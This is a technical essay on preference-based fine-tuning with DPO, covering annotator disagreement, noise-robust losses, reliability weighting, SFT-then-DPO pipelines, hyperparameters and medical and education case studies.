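If annotators make their mistakes independently, a majority vote removes many of them. Three annotators who are each right 75% of the time produce a correct majority 84% of the time, and five do so 90% of the time. But on some prompts a confident tone misleads most readers, and adding annotators then makes the vote less accurate. If each annotator is right only 45% of the time, three produce a correct majority 43% of the time, and 101 do so only about 16% of the time.

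Suppose a comparison takes six minutes, a crowd worker earns $10 an hour, and a pharmacist earns $110 an hour. Before fees, a label then costs $1 from the crowd worker and $11 from the pharmacist. Suppose also that the pharmacist is right 90% of the time on both kinds of prompts.

| Labels for one pair | Cost | Correct on ordinary prompts | Correct on misleading prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crowd worker | $1 | 75% | 45% |
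| Three crowd workers | $3 | 84% | 43% |
| Five crowd workers | $5 | 90% | 41% |
| Eleven crowd workers | $11 | 97% | 37% |
| One pharmacist | $11 | 90% | 90% |

Five crowd workers label ordinary prompts as well as the pharmacist does for less than half the price, but spending more on crowd workers makes the label steadily worse when the prompt is misleading.

Even on ordinary prompts, five votes per pair may be a poor use of money. By the rule of thumb above, $5,000 buys 5,000 pairs with one crowd vote each, worth about 1,250 error-free pairs. The same money buys 1,000 pairs with five crowd votes each, worth about 630 error-free pairs, or pharmacist labels worth about 290. So if errors are random and new pairs cost nothing to generate, a developer should collect single cheap labels on as many pairs as possible. Repeated votes are more useful for test sets, where each label needs to be right.

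Average accuracy can hide misleading prompts, which most workers get wrong. If workers are right 82.5% of the time on four fifths of the prompts and 45% of the time on the rest, their overall accuracy is 75%. Taking the majority of five votes per pair raises accuracy to 85%, but with hundreds of votes it falls back towards 80%, because the majority is then wrong on nearly every misleading prompt. Several crowd labels can replace an expert's only if workers are right more than half the time on that kind of prompt and don't copy or share one another's mistakes. Checking this requires expert labels on a sample from each topic. At these prices, 300 expert labels cost $3,300.

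### Correcting the loss

Label smoothing, which researchers also call conservative DPO, treats every label as if it had a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.25 and beta at 0.1, the loss for a single pair is lowest at a margin of 11, so training no longer pushes the margin up without limit. But smoothing acts like a second round of flips instead of undoing the first. In the example where flips have already cut support for the warning from 90% to 70%, smoothing lowers the target margin from 8.5 to 4.1.

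Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the second term instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the ordinary DPO loss on correct labels, and the target margin returns to 22. The flip rate must be known, below one half and the same for every pair. Overestimating it can make the margin grow without limit again. This happens if a developer assumes that a quarter of the labels are wrong when none are, because the formula then implies that 130% of pharmacists prefer the warning. The correction also strengthens the push from every pair, including the flipped ones, and works only if correct pairs outnumber flipped ones.

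In their main experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped. The corrected loss gave an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for label smoothing.

A later test was less favorable. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 general comparisons, with some of the labels flipped at random. The table shows each method's win rate against DPO trained on the original labels, as judged by a reward model.

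| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The noise-corrected loss recovered only part of the performance lost to the flipped labels, even though the researchers gave it the true flip rate. Label smoothing did worse than no correction. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) added no flips in *PLC-DPO*, and label smoothing also did worse than ordinary DPO in 18 of 21 tests across three models and seven benchmarks.

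The two methods at the bottom of the table treat each pair separately. PLC-DPO, which Cho and colleagues developed, uses the model's margin to estimate whether a label is correct, reversed or should be a tie, and mixes the three corresponding losses. RW-DPO, from Luo and colleagues, gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 leaves the label as it is, 0.5 ignores it and 0 reverses it. RW-DPO lowers the weight only when the label clearly contradicts the model's preference.

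Much of the advantage of RW-DPO and PLC-DPO over ordinary DPO probably comes from softening the training in general, rather than from finding the wrong labels. Both methods beat ordinary DPO even when no labels had been flipped. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11 to 13% of the correct ones, and PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than random corrections would have.

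A more serious concern with expert data is that both methods treat a label as more likely to be wrong when it conflicts with the model's own ranking. If the model confidently ranks the cheerful reply about ibuprofen higher, the method may weaken or reverse a pharmacist's correction, which is one of the most valuable labels in the dataset.

These corrections also do little about systematic errors. In one set of simulations, Luo and colleagues made the label flips depend on a feature unrelated to quality, much as crowd workers might reward a confident tone. The angle between the learned preferences and the true ones was 0.59 for ordinary DPO, 0.57 for RW-DPO and 0.15 for a model trained on the correct labels.

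### Ties, reliability weights and dropped pairs

Many developers leave tied pairs out of training. The developers of Llama 3, for example, used only pairs in which the chosen response was clearly better. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, instead replaced the Bradley-Terry model with older models that give ties a probability of their own. In one of these, the Rao-Kupper model, the probabilities are

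$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(\beta m - t), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2t}-1)\,\sigma(\beta m - t)\,\sigma(-\beta m - t)$$

where $t$ is the smallest difference in reward that an annotator notices. The researchers set $t$ to $\log 3$, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. A win still pushes the margin up, but a tie pushes it towards zero, which keeps the two responses' relative probability where the reference model had it.

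In experiments on translation and summarization, adding tied pairs to the training data made the output worse with ordinary DPO but not with the tie-aware versions. The tie-aware versions reached about the same quality as DPO trained only on clear preferences while staying closer to the reference model, so the benefit is stability more than better answers. They also learned to recognize ties. On new translation pairs, the Rao-Kupper version identified 72% of the ties, compared with 33% for DPO trained only on clear preferences. All the ties came from automatic scores, however, so we don't know whether ties declared by experts would work as well.

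When annotators of different skill label the same pair, a developer can weight their votes. If annotators err independently and one is right with probability $a$, the best weight for that person's vote is $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. A pharmacist who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and a crowd worker who is right 75% of the time gets 1.10. If three such workers choose the cheerful reply and the pharmacist chooses the warning, the cheerful reply leads by 1.10, which corresponds to a 75% probability that it is better. The developer can use that probability in the smoothed loss in place of $1-\varepsilon$.

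This result is clearly wrong for a dangerous drug interaction, because the 75% accuracy assumed for the workers is too high for that subject. If they are right only 45% of the time on drug interactions, each of their votes has a weight of -0.20, and the probability that the warning is better rises to 94%. Reliability weights therefore need to come from prompts on the same subject.

Annotators' reliability is usually measured by checking their work against known answers, but chatbot users' questions have no answer key. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose showing each user one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's response more often, while someone clicking at random would choose it half the time. The method then statistically estimates each user's attentiveness from their choices.

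The test used 400 simulated users who each made 50 comparisons, with a reward model standing in for an attentive person. DPO training used only the labels from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive, instead of weighting users. In the first simulation, a fifth of the users clicked mostly at random. In the second, attentiveness varied more smoothly. The table gives win rates against the model before training.

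| Prompts | Users | All labels | Most attentive 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | A fifth mostly random | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | Smoothly varying | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | A fifth mostly random | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | Smoothly varying | 67% | 68% |

Filtering helped whenever the two responses came from different models, even though it left less data. It didn't help when both came from the same model, because attentive users then had no stronger model to favor. This is a problem for DPO, which usually works best when both responses come from the model being trained. Filtering could also misclassify experts as careless. For example, a pharmacist who often prefers the weaker model because it gets drug interactions right would look like someone clicking at random.

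The simplest remedy is to drop every pair on which annotators disagree, or at least the most disputed ones, as Wang and colleagues did for HelpSteer3-Preference. If three workers are each right 75% of the time, keeping only unanimous pairs leaves 44% of the data, and 96% of those labels are correct. On prompts where each worker is right 45% of the time, it leaves 26% of the pairs, and only 35% of their labels are correct. Requiring unanimity therefore helps remove careless errors but not misconceptions that annotators share. It can also discard much of the data, including half the expert data in MultiPref, where the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items.

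### When both sides are right

Suppose a man with early prostate cancer asks whether to choose surgery or radiotherapy. For many patients the two offer similar survival, but surgery more often causes incontinence and radiotherapy more often causes bowel problems. A hundred specialists compare two answers, one recommending surgery and the other radiotherapy. The 60 urologists prefer the first, the 40 radiation oncologists prefer the second, and all have good reasons.

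If the developer keeps all 100 labels, DPO trains the model toward a modest margin of 4.1 in favor of surgery. If a majority vote reduces them to one label, the data contains only "surgery is better", and nothing limits the margin. If the developer had hired 60 radiation oncologists and 40 urologists, the label would be reversed. Dropping the pair avoids this, but then the model gets no preference training on a question that patients badly need answered carefully. Removing annotators who often disagree with the majority is even worse, because it could remove a whole specialty.

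*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar divide in mental health. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. Agreement was poor on all eight, with intraclass correlations from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 means identical ratings. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicide and self-harm than about those on ADHD.

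Interviews suggested why the psychiatrists disagreed. One asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether the person would keep talking and seek help, and a third about whether the response suited people from different cultures. The third also wanted chatbots to say explicitly that they are not professionals, and gave 92% of the responses a 2 out of 5 for how well they set boundaries. When the first psychiatrist gave a 4 on that scale, the third nearly always gave a 2, and the average of 3 matches neither view.

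These ratings probably overstate how much the psychiatrists would disagree about preference pairs. A strict rater and a lenient one can give very different scores and still choose the same response, because strictness lowers both scores equally. But raters with different priorities can also disagree about which response is better. A psychiatrist who worries most about immediate harm may choose a firm referral to a crisis line, while one who worries that the person will close the chat may choose a warmer reply. The study also had only three raters, who scored each response once.

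Coyne points out that whether to preserve disagreement or average it away is a design decision, and that companies' technical reports often explain it only partly or not at all. A developer can at least keep every annotator's label and specialty. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that majority voting can underrepresent some social groups, and lists methods that use separate labels to personalize a model or consider each group's preferences. But a few labels per item may not be enough to tell a real disagreement from a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, warns that with three annotators, a two-to-one split may reflect a real difference in values or one person misreading the post.

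Developers can also include the expert's viewpoint in the prompt. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach before they begin. The developer could then add "prioritize immediate safety" to the prompts that one psychiatrist judged and "prioritize continued engagement" to those that another judged, so that their choices no longer conflict. This suits a crisis line, whose operator can decide which approach to use. It suits a general chatbot less well, because the developer can't know whether the next user is in danger or just curious. Jafari and colleagues did not train a model this way, so the recommendation is untested.

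For the man with prostate cancer, a better answer than either recommendation would say that survival is similar, describe the side effects of both treatments and ask which ones worry him most. Urologists and radiation oncologists might both prefer it to an answer that pushes one treatment, so a pair that split annotators 60-40 could be replaced with one on which nearly all of them agree. Both groups should check that the new answer is fair. This approach works only where both positions are defensible. It would be dangerous, for example, to present the safety of taking ibuprofen with warfarin as a matter of debate.

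### Annotations without a settled preference

All these methods assume that annotators have preferences to record, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that they often don't. When asked for an opinion, people tend to give one even if they have never thought about the question, or they form one on the spot from whatever stands out in the wording.

The researchers looked for annotators who had rated the same or very similar content more than once. One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a nearly equivalent request worded differently. Ratings of the same or similar content differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20% of cases in one dataset and 36% in the other.

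The inconsistent annotators also tended to rate prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points on average, so removing such annotators can change what a dataset treats as harmful. Here, filtering them out changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

This doesn't show that the new verdicts are more accurate. Part of the link may be mechanical, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The data are also harm ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete responses can be easier, especially when one is clearly better. They leave open whether filtering would improve a trained model.

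A developer can interpret disagreement among experts with little extra labelling by showing each expert some of the same pairs again a few weeks later, with the answers in the opposite order. Suppose every pharmacist leans towards the same answer in each pair but picks it only 80% of the time. Each pharmacist will contradict herself on about 32% of repeated pairs, and any two pharmacists will contradict each other equally often, despite having no real difference of opinion. If two groups of experts contradict each other much more often than their members contradict themselves, there is probably a real difference of opinion, and the developer should keep both sides' labels.

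## Training: supervised fine-tuning first, then DPO

Suppose a developer has 1,000 cleaned preference pairs from pharmacists and 300 answers that the pharmacists wrote themselves. Training would then go roughly as follows:

1. Set aside about a tenth of the prompts, along with every pair built from them, for checking the model later.
2. Fine-tune the model on the written answers.
3. Freeze a copy of the result as the reference model.
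4. Train on the pairs with DPO, usually for one epoch (a single pass through the data), and save several versions along the way.
5. Have each saved version answer the held-out prompts, and keep the version with the best answers.

Ideally, the pharmacists compare answers written by the fine-tuned model, so the developer should finish fine-tuning before collecting most of the pairs. The reference model is frozen, so the developer can compute its log-probabilities once and then remove it from memory, as *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes.

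### Why SFT comes first

SFT makes good answers common enough for experts to compare them with bad ones. If a model gives the right dose in only 2% of its answers, about 4% of pairs will contain one right dose and one wrong one. If SFT raises the rate to 40%, 48% will. DPO can then use about 480 of every 1,000 comparisons to train the model to prefer the right dose, instead of about 40.

SFT also supplies the reference model. If that model strongly favors the cheerful reply, as in the warfarin example, the cheerful reply can remain more likely even after successful DPO training.

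*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) used more than 1,000 training runs to find the best way to divide a fixed number of examples between SFT and DPO. The runs started from pretrained models that had not been trained to answer questions. DPO alone worked poorly for mathematics, because these models often replied with a single word or phrase, and even 10,000 examples did not reliably teach them the required step-by-step format. Using less than 10% of the examples for SFT first fixed this and improved results on grade-school mathematics by 15 to 20%. With more examples, the best mix often had about three preference pairs for every demonstration.

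In an experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues, SFT alone did best with fewer than 1,000 examples. DPO could still be useful for a small expert dataset, because most developers start from a model that has already had general SFT. The researchers also assumed that a demonstration costs the same as a comparison, but comparisons are usually cheaper.

A developer can skip further SFT if the model already answers in the right format and gets a fair share of its answers right. Sampling ten answers to each of 50 prompts is a quick way to check.

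In one case, DPO worked almost as well without SFT. Feng and Yang trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to decide whether two questions mean the same thing (*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, 2026). Accuracy was 89.5% with DPO alone, 89.9% with SFT alone and 90.1% with SFT followed by DPO. They ran each version once, so these differences could be noise.

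The task also makes the two methods nearly identical, because there are only two possible labels and the paper's DPO loss has no reference model. If $z$ is the log odds of the correct label, SFT minimizes $-\log\sigma(z)$ and this version of DPO minimizes $-\log\sigma(\beta z)$, so both raise the odds of the correct label. Medical advice can take many forms, so the result is weak evidence for skipping SFT when training a model to give it.

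### How good the two responses need to be

Neither response in a pair has to be excellent. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Geng, Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on answers from two smaller models. They marked the 3-billion-parameter model's answer as chosen and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's as rejected, without checking which was better. The trained model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, although the model that wrote the chosen answers averaged only 57.5. Training on Tülu 3's original preference data, which came from much stronger models and was judged by GPT-4o, gave a score of 63.0.

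SFT on weak answers can make a model worse. In another experiment, it lowered the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on pairs containing the same chosen answers raised it to 64.5. SFT trains the model to copy the chosen answer, including its weaknesses, while DPO trains it to shift toward what distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one.

DPO can push a model far beyond its examples. When Geng and colleagues used DPO to make a model prefer answers with three bold headings to answers with two, the average number of headings rose from 5.9 to 81.1. SFT on the three-heading answers lowered it to 4.4. If pharmacists' chosen answers tend to be slightly longer than the rejected ones, DPO could exaggerate length in the same way.

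Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets with different gaps in quality between the chosen and rejected responses. Benchmark scores rose with the gap until it reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then leveled off. Once the chosen responses were about as good as the model's own, making them better added little.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, started from the same model and concluded that the quality of the chosen response matters most. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses roughly constant raised scores on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap by replacing only the rejected responses raised scores by just 0.8 to 1.4 points.

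These results may be compatible. Pan and colleagues' weaker chosen responses may have been worse than the model's own, and Geng and colleagues also found that quality matters below that level. Pan and colleagues' main measure was AlpacaEval 2, which tests general conversation, while Geng and colleagues averaged many tests of knowledge, mathematics and code. Neither study used experts to judge the responses, so it is unclear how large a gap an expert dataset needs.

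In expert pairs, the chosen response should reasonably be at least as good as the model's usual answer, and clearly better than the rejected one on something the expert cares about. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) automates the first check. Before each epoch, the model generates a new answer to every prompt, and the method drops a pair if a reward model scores the new answer above the chosen one. This improved DPO in experiments with small models. In medicine, though, a reward model that scores fluent answers higher might cause the method to discard the pairs in which a pharmacist chose a correct but awkwardly worded answer.

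Clear differences also make labels more reliable. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compared sets of 5,000 pairs and found that sets with larger quality gaps between the two responses consistently worked better, probably because an AI judge was less likely to have ranked those responses in the wrong order. But the rejected response needn't be the worst available. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) got good results from rejected responses about two standard deviations below the average reward for their prompt. Pairs with subtle differences are still worth keeping when a pharmacist is sure that one answer contains a serious error.

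### Whose answers to use

Sampling both responses from the model in training, the usual choice, also helps by keeping the chosen response near the model's own level. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that a pair's value depends partly on the model and the training setup, so a pair that helps one model may not help another.

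Geng and colleagues' main experiment shows that outside answers can still be useful. But the two datasets that gave the worst results paired answers from a 72-billion-parameter model with answers from models of 32 and 14 billion parameters, all much stronger than the model being trained. The log-probabilities of both responses fell, and the model was worse after DPO than before. They suspect that training suppressed good behavior along with bad.

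Generating only part of the data with the model being trained may be enough. When Pan and colleagues did this for 10% of their data, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, and 20% gave almost the same result. But the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by about two points.

Expert-written answers have a different problem. If a pharmacist's answer is always the chosen response and the model's own answer is always the rejected one, DPO may largely repeat SFT. With a small beta, the weight on every pair stays close to one half, so the average training step raises the pharmacist's answers and lowers the model's answers about equally. If the rejected answers are fresh samples from the current model, the second part averages out to zero:

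$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all responses always add up to 1, so their total can't change. This leaves the ordinary SFT update, plus a small penalty for moving away from the reference model. Pan and colleagues derived this result and tested it. On one dataset, further SFT on the chosen responses gave an AlpacaEval 2 score of 35.8, compared with 37.6 for DPO. On a second dataset, the scores were 18.7 and 19.0. If the developer samples the rejected answers only once, as in standard DPO, the argument holds at the start of training and becomes less accurate as the model changes.

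Feng and Yang also found only small gains from DPO after SFT. One of their tests used 65 to 325 pairs, each comparing Shakespeare's own lines with the model's attempt to continue the sonnet.

Tests of DPO need further SFT as a control. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested nine versions of DPO on models that answer questions about medical images. On one model, the nine versions improved accuracy by 0.3 to 3.3 percentage points, while SFT on matched data improved it by 2.3. Much of the apparent benefit of DPO could therefore have come from extra training on correct answers.

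Kim and colleagues got better results with pairs of answers that had the same length and tone but differed in a single wrong detail, such as "left" instead of "right". Accuracy was 45.5%, compared with 42.0% for the best of the nine versions and 41.0% for SFT. GPT-4o inserted the errors, so no expert had compared the answers.

### Separate stages and repeated rounds

A thousand expert pairs can have little effect when mixed into a large general dataset. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, trained its 7-billion-parameter Instruct model on 260,000 preference pairs. If 1,000 expert pairs were added, they would make up 0.4% of the total, or about one expert pair in every four batches of 64. The developer could repeat each expert pair 20 times to raise that share, but the model might then memorize the pairs.

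Training on the expert pairs in a separate DPO stage, after general training, gives them much more influence. The generally trained model becomes the new reference model, and the developer can measure what the expert data added by testing the model before and after this stage. The main danger is that the model loses abilities the expert prompts don't cover. Mixing in some general pairs, perhaps one for each expert pair, should reduce this risk without outweighing the expert data.

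Several rounds of DPO make sense if the model starts making new kinds of mistakes. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes a method that splits the dataset into parts and uses the current model as the reference for the next part. But every new reference allows the model to move further from where it began. If both rounds teach the same preferences, the formula for the optimal model gives

$$\pi_2 \propto \pi_1\exp(r/\beta) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(2r/\beta)$$

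Two rounds with beta at 0.1 have the same target model as one round with beta at 0.05. A second round is worth the risk mainly when experts have compared new answers from the updated model. Most developers with a small budget should start with one round.

### Beta, learning rate and length of training

Beta is often between 0.03 and 0.1, according to Pan and colleagues. In the earlier example with 90% agreement, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the best margin from 22 to 7.3. But beta alone can't prevent overtraining when each pair has only one label. In Feng and Yang's test, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

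Values of beta are comparable only if the loss is the same. *Olmo 3* uses a beta of 5, but its loss divides each response's log-ratio by the number of tokens. This has the same effect as a beta of 0.05 in the standard loss when both responses are 100 tokens long, and 0.01 when both are 500 tokens long.

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. *Olmo 3* used $1\times10^{-6}$ for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model and $8\times10^{-8}$ for a reasoning model of the same size, so no single value suits every model. Performance peaked at a point that depended on the task and then fell with further training, so the researchers tried several learning rates and dataset sizes. For a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a developer could reasonably start with a beta of 0.1 and try learning rates between $1\times10^{-7}$ and $1\times10^{-6}$.

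One epoch of DPO is the safest default. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) found that DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. The best stopping point varies, so it helps to compare versions saved during training. With 1,000 pairs in batches of eight, one epoch is 125 steps, so saving a version every 25 steps would give the developer five to compare.

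The developer can update all of a model's weights or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes them and trains small added matrices. For a weight matrix of 768 by 768, LoRA with a rank of 8 trains about 12,000 numbers instead of 590,000. In Feng and Yang's experiments, full updates reached 90.1% after DPO and LoRA reached 88.5%, a larger difference than DPO made. LoRA saved no time on their small model. On larger models, its lower memory use may be reason enough to choose it. Raghavendra and colleagues used LoRA for all their runs. If memory allows, a developer should try both, since LoRA may limit overfitting on a small expert dataset by training fewer weights.

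### What happened in infertility care

*The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a case of DPO going wrong at a hospital in Chengdu, China. The team used 8,201 patient records to train an 8-billion-parameter medical model. For each patient, the model had to explain its reasoning and then give the type of infertility, an initial diagnosis, a treatment strategy, a regimen for stimulating the ovaries and a starting hormone dose.

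The physicians' decisions in the records served as the correct answers. ChatGPT-4o wrote the accompanying reasoning, following examples that two physicians had prepared. After ten epochs of SFT, the researchers had the model answer the training cases again and selected 1,678 alignment cases: 1,000 general cases, 628 from categories that the model often confused, and 50 from two rare or difficult treatment types. They built the DPO pairs from the physicians' recorded decisions and the model's own output, so no physician compared two responses to create them.

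The researchers compared DPO with SFT alone and with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each case, a program scores them, and training favors those that score above the group's average. Here the score depended on every field except the diagnosis. The table shows results on 821 new cases.

| Measure | SFT | DPO, one epoch | GRPO |
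|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type | 92.6% | 92.2% | 92.6% |
| Treatment strategy | 73.8% | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| Stimulation regimen | 63.7% | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| At least one correct diagnosis | 87.5% | 41.3% | 89.4% |
| All diagnoses correct | 16.1% | 4.6% | 20.3% |
| Average dose error | 43.9 IU | 45.1 IU | 44.9 IU |

DPO's gain in treatment strategy amounts to about ten patients and could easily be chance. Even GRPO's larger gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The fall in diagnostic accuracy is far too large to be chance, although a language model judged whether the diagnoses matched. Of these fields, the model answered only diagnosis in free text, so likelihood displacement is one plausible cause of the fall.

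More training made the model much worse:

| Measure | One epoch | Two epochs | Up to ten epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type | 92.2% | 72% | 53.6% |
| Treatment strategy | 75.0% | 12% | 9.4% |
| Stimulation regimen | 60.9% | 38% | 18% |
| Average dose error | 45.1 IU | 55.5 IU | 58.5 IU |

Recommending standard in vitro fertilization to everyone would have given the right treatment strategy in 59% of the test cases, so the model was not defaulting to the most common answer. It may have learned to avoid that answer during DPO, because the SFT model recommended common treatments too often, which would have made them frequent among the rejected responses.

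The longest run was supposed to stop early, once the loss on held-out pairs stopped improving. That rule did not prevent the collapse, so a developer should also check the model's answers.

The study gives strong reason to avoid repeated epochs on a small dataset, but little evidence about DPO on real expert comparisons. If the charted answers served as the chosen responses, the model had already trained on them for ten epochs of SFT. In at least 300 of the general cases, the model had already chosen the right treatment and regimen, so it may have learned little from those pairs except wording. GRPO also had the advantage of scoring new answers during training.

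The blinded specialist review did not include the DPO model, so we can't infer from it what specialists would have thought of that model's answers. Two specialists who co-wrote the study compared the SFT answer, the GRPO answer and the charted plan with added reasoning in 100 cases. They chose the SFT answer as best 51.2% of the time, the GRPO answer 26.2% and the charted plan 22.6%. Their ratings agreed only marginally (weighted kappa 0.05), partly because nearly all the scores were high. In direct comparisons, one specialist preferred SFT to GRPO 77.5% of the time and the other 54%.

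### Warning signs during training

During DPO, the margin between preferred and rejected answers can grow substantially while accuracy barely improves. *MedLLM* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to train a medical model with 0.1 billion parameters on pairs of correct and incorrect exam answers. The average difference in log-probability between them, without subtracting the reference model's, grew from 0.104 to 0.540. A correct answer therefore went from about 1.1 times as likely as an incorrect one to 1.7 times, but average accuracy on four benchmarks rose only from 37.0% to 38.4%.

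Such a difference can grow on questions the model already answers correctly, without improving accuracy. *DA-DPO* (2026), a study of models that read images, found that standard DPO overtrains especially on easy pairs. The researchers held out 10% of their data and tracked rewards for easy and hard pairs separately. Any developer can do the same with expert pairs.

Another warning sign is likelihood displacement, DPO's frequent failure to make chosen responses more likely. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) attribute this failure to the strong influence of rejected responses on the loss, and propose a version of DPO that limits this influence.

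General abilities need a separate test because preference training can weaken them. When Pan and colleagues trained a model on pairs from the Open Assistant 2 dataset, its score for following explicit instructions fell from 74.3 to 72.3 with the best chosen responses and to 66.5 with poor ones. A pharmacist who reads only answers about medicines could easily miss this decline.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to try |
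|---|---|---|
| The margin rises but held-out answers stop improving | The model is widening the margin on easy pairs or memorizing labels | Go back to an earlier version, remove some easy pairs and collect comparisons on prompts the model still gets wrong |
| Chosen responses become less likely | The two responses are too similar, or both are much better than the model's own | Lower the learning rate, add an SFT term, remove the most similar pairs or use the model's own answers |
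| Answers keep getting longer | The chosen responses are usually longer | Balance the lengths in the dataset or try a length-normalized loss |
| Scores on general tasks fall | The prompts are too narrow, the chosen responses are weak or training has gone on too long | Mix in general pairs, remove weak chosen responses, raise beta or stop earlier |

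## What experiments show about output quality

A training run can avoid all these warning signs without improving the model's answers, so checking for improvement requires comparing those answers with another model's. Researchers in education, medicine and counselling have done this for models trained with DPO, and most report gains. But in most of these studies, no expert compared two answers to create the training pairs. A gain over a model without this training also doesn't show that SFT alone would have done worse.

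### Feedback for a probability course

Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech (2025) collected expert choices as a by-product of grading in *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*. In a Stanford probability course with about 300 students a term, teaching assistants saw two suggested comments on each student's answer and could send one, edit it or write their own. One suggestion came from GPT-4o, the other from an 8-billion-parameter model trained for the course. The first version of the small model was trained only with SFT on feedback from past courses. After each assignment, the researchers trained a new version with DPO, using 1,408 pairs on average.

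In the main test, ten current or former members of the course staff compared comments without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the DPO model's comment 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 40.2%, and judged neither suitable for students in the remaining 3%. They described the DPO comments as more specific and encouraging, though sometimes wordy or awkward.

The staff also rated how insightful each comment was on a scale from 1 to 5. The DPO model averaged 3.13, the SFT model 2.82 and GPT-4o 2.79. Training the small model to imitate past feedback therefore only brought it level with GPT-4o, and the staff noticed that the SFT model's comments often mirrored the reference solution. However, they rated the SFT and DPO models in separate comparisons with GPT-4o, not directly against each other.

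It is also unclear how much of the difference came from DPO. The paper says the researchers applied DPO to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's general chat model, and doesn't mention starting from the SFT version. The project page, *dpo feedback*, doesn't settle this either. If they started from Meta's model, the DPO and SFT models differed in their data as well as their training method. If they started from the SFT model, the DPO model had extra training on newer comments from the same course. Either way, a model with further SFT on the chosen comments would have been a better control.

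When a teaching assistant sent a suggestion unchanged, that produced one pair, which recorded a real expert choice between two machine-written comments. When she edited a suggestion or wrote her own comment, that produced two pairs, with her text chosen over each of the two suggestions. If staff edit or write a share $w$ of the comments, their text is the chosen response in $2w/(1+w)$ of the pairs. The last column of the table gives this fraction for the four rounds without technical problems.

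| Round | Course model's comment | GPT-4o's comment | Staff's own comment | Pairs with staff text as chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (SFT) | 12.5% | 16.3% | 71.2% | 83% |
| 2 (DPO) | 29.7% | 21.1% | 49.2% | 66% |
| 3 (DPO) | 16.3% | 14.8% | 68.9% | 82% |
| 5 (DPO) | 27.5% | 13.8% | 58.7% | 74% |

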